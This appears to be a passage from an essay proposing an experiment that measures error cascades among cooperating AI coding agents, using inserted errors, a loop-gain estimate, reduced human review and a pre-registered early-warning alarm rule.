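The method is much more likely to work on a small AI system that researchers can deliberately disturb. Kasirzadeh describes error cascades, in which AI systems build on one another's flawed output. Researchers could create such a system by having a group of AI agents work on the same software project in an isolated computing environment. The loop gain g is the average number of new errors that one error causes before an agent or human reviewer removes it, and errors multiply if g is above 1.

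The researchers could measure g by starting two copies of the project from the same state, inserting harmless errors into one, and counting the additional errors that appear in that copy. Repeating this many times would average out chance differences between the copies. This is an advantage of studying AI systems over lakes, which ecologists cannot copy exactly.

Suppose the researchers insert 100 errors and track each round of work, where g is the average number of new errors each error causes in the next round. If g is 0.5, the inserted errors cause about 100 more in total, and the disturbance falls to 37% of its initial size in about 1.4 rounds. If g is 0.9, they cause about 900 more, and the same recovery takes 9.5 rounds. If the number of new errors per error follows a Poisson distribution and g is 0.8, the standard error of the first-round estimate of g is about 0.09 with 100 inserted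 errors and about 0.045 with 400. The researchers would have to spread 400 errors over repeated trials to avoid overwhelming the project.

The pressure could be a gradual cut in how much of the work human reviewers check. A fair test would need several groups of runs:

- In one group, the cuts continue until errors multiply.
- In another, the cuts stop just before that point, so that these runs are under similar pressure but don't tip.
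- In a third, the level of review stays constant while the tasks arrive in larger bursts. This makes the number of errors fluctuate more without changing g.

Before starting, the researchers would define failure, set a deadline and publish an alarm rule. For example, they could raise an alarm when the estimate of g exceeds 0.8 in two tests in a row, and count the alarm as correct if errors pass a fixed limit within 20 rounds. They could develop the rule on some runs and score it on new ones. With 100 runs that tip, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. The alarm would also have to beat simpler rules based on the number of unresolved errors or the share of work reviewed.

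A network like this also nearly meets three conditions that Du Plessis and colleagues list for deciding how to respond to a warning. Decision-makers should have some idea of the possible futures, know which actions are available, and be able to estimate their costs and benefits. The operator can restore the reviews and compare the reviewers' time with the work a cascade would destroy. A government facing a possible social collapse in 2040 would have to guess at all three.

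A good result would apply to networks of this kind under gradual pressure, but companies often replace a model in one step. If g is 0.6 with the old model and 1.1 with the new one, the network crosses the threshold without first slowing down. Inserting errors into a test copy of the new system before the replacement could still reveal that g is above 1, and would probably be more useful to the company than watching the old system's fluctuations.
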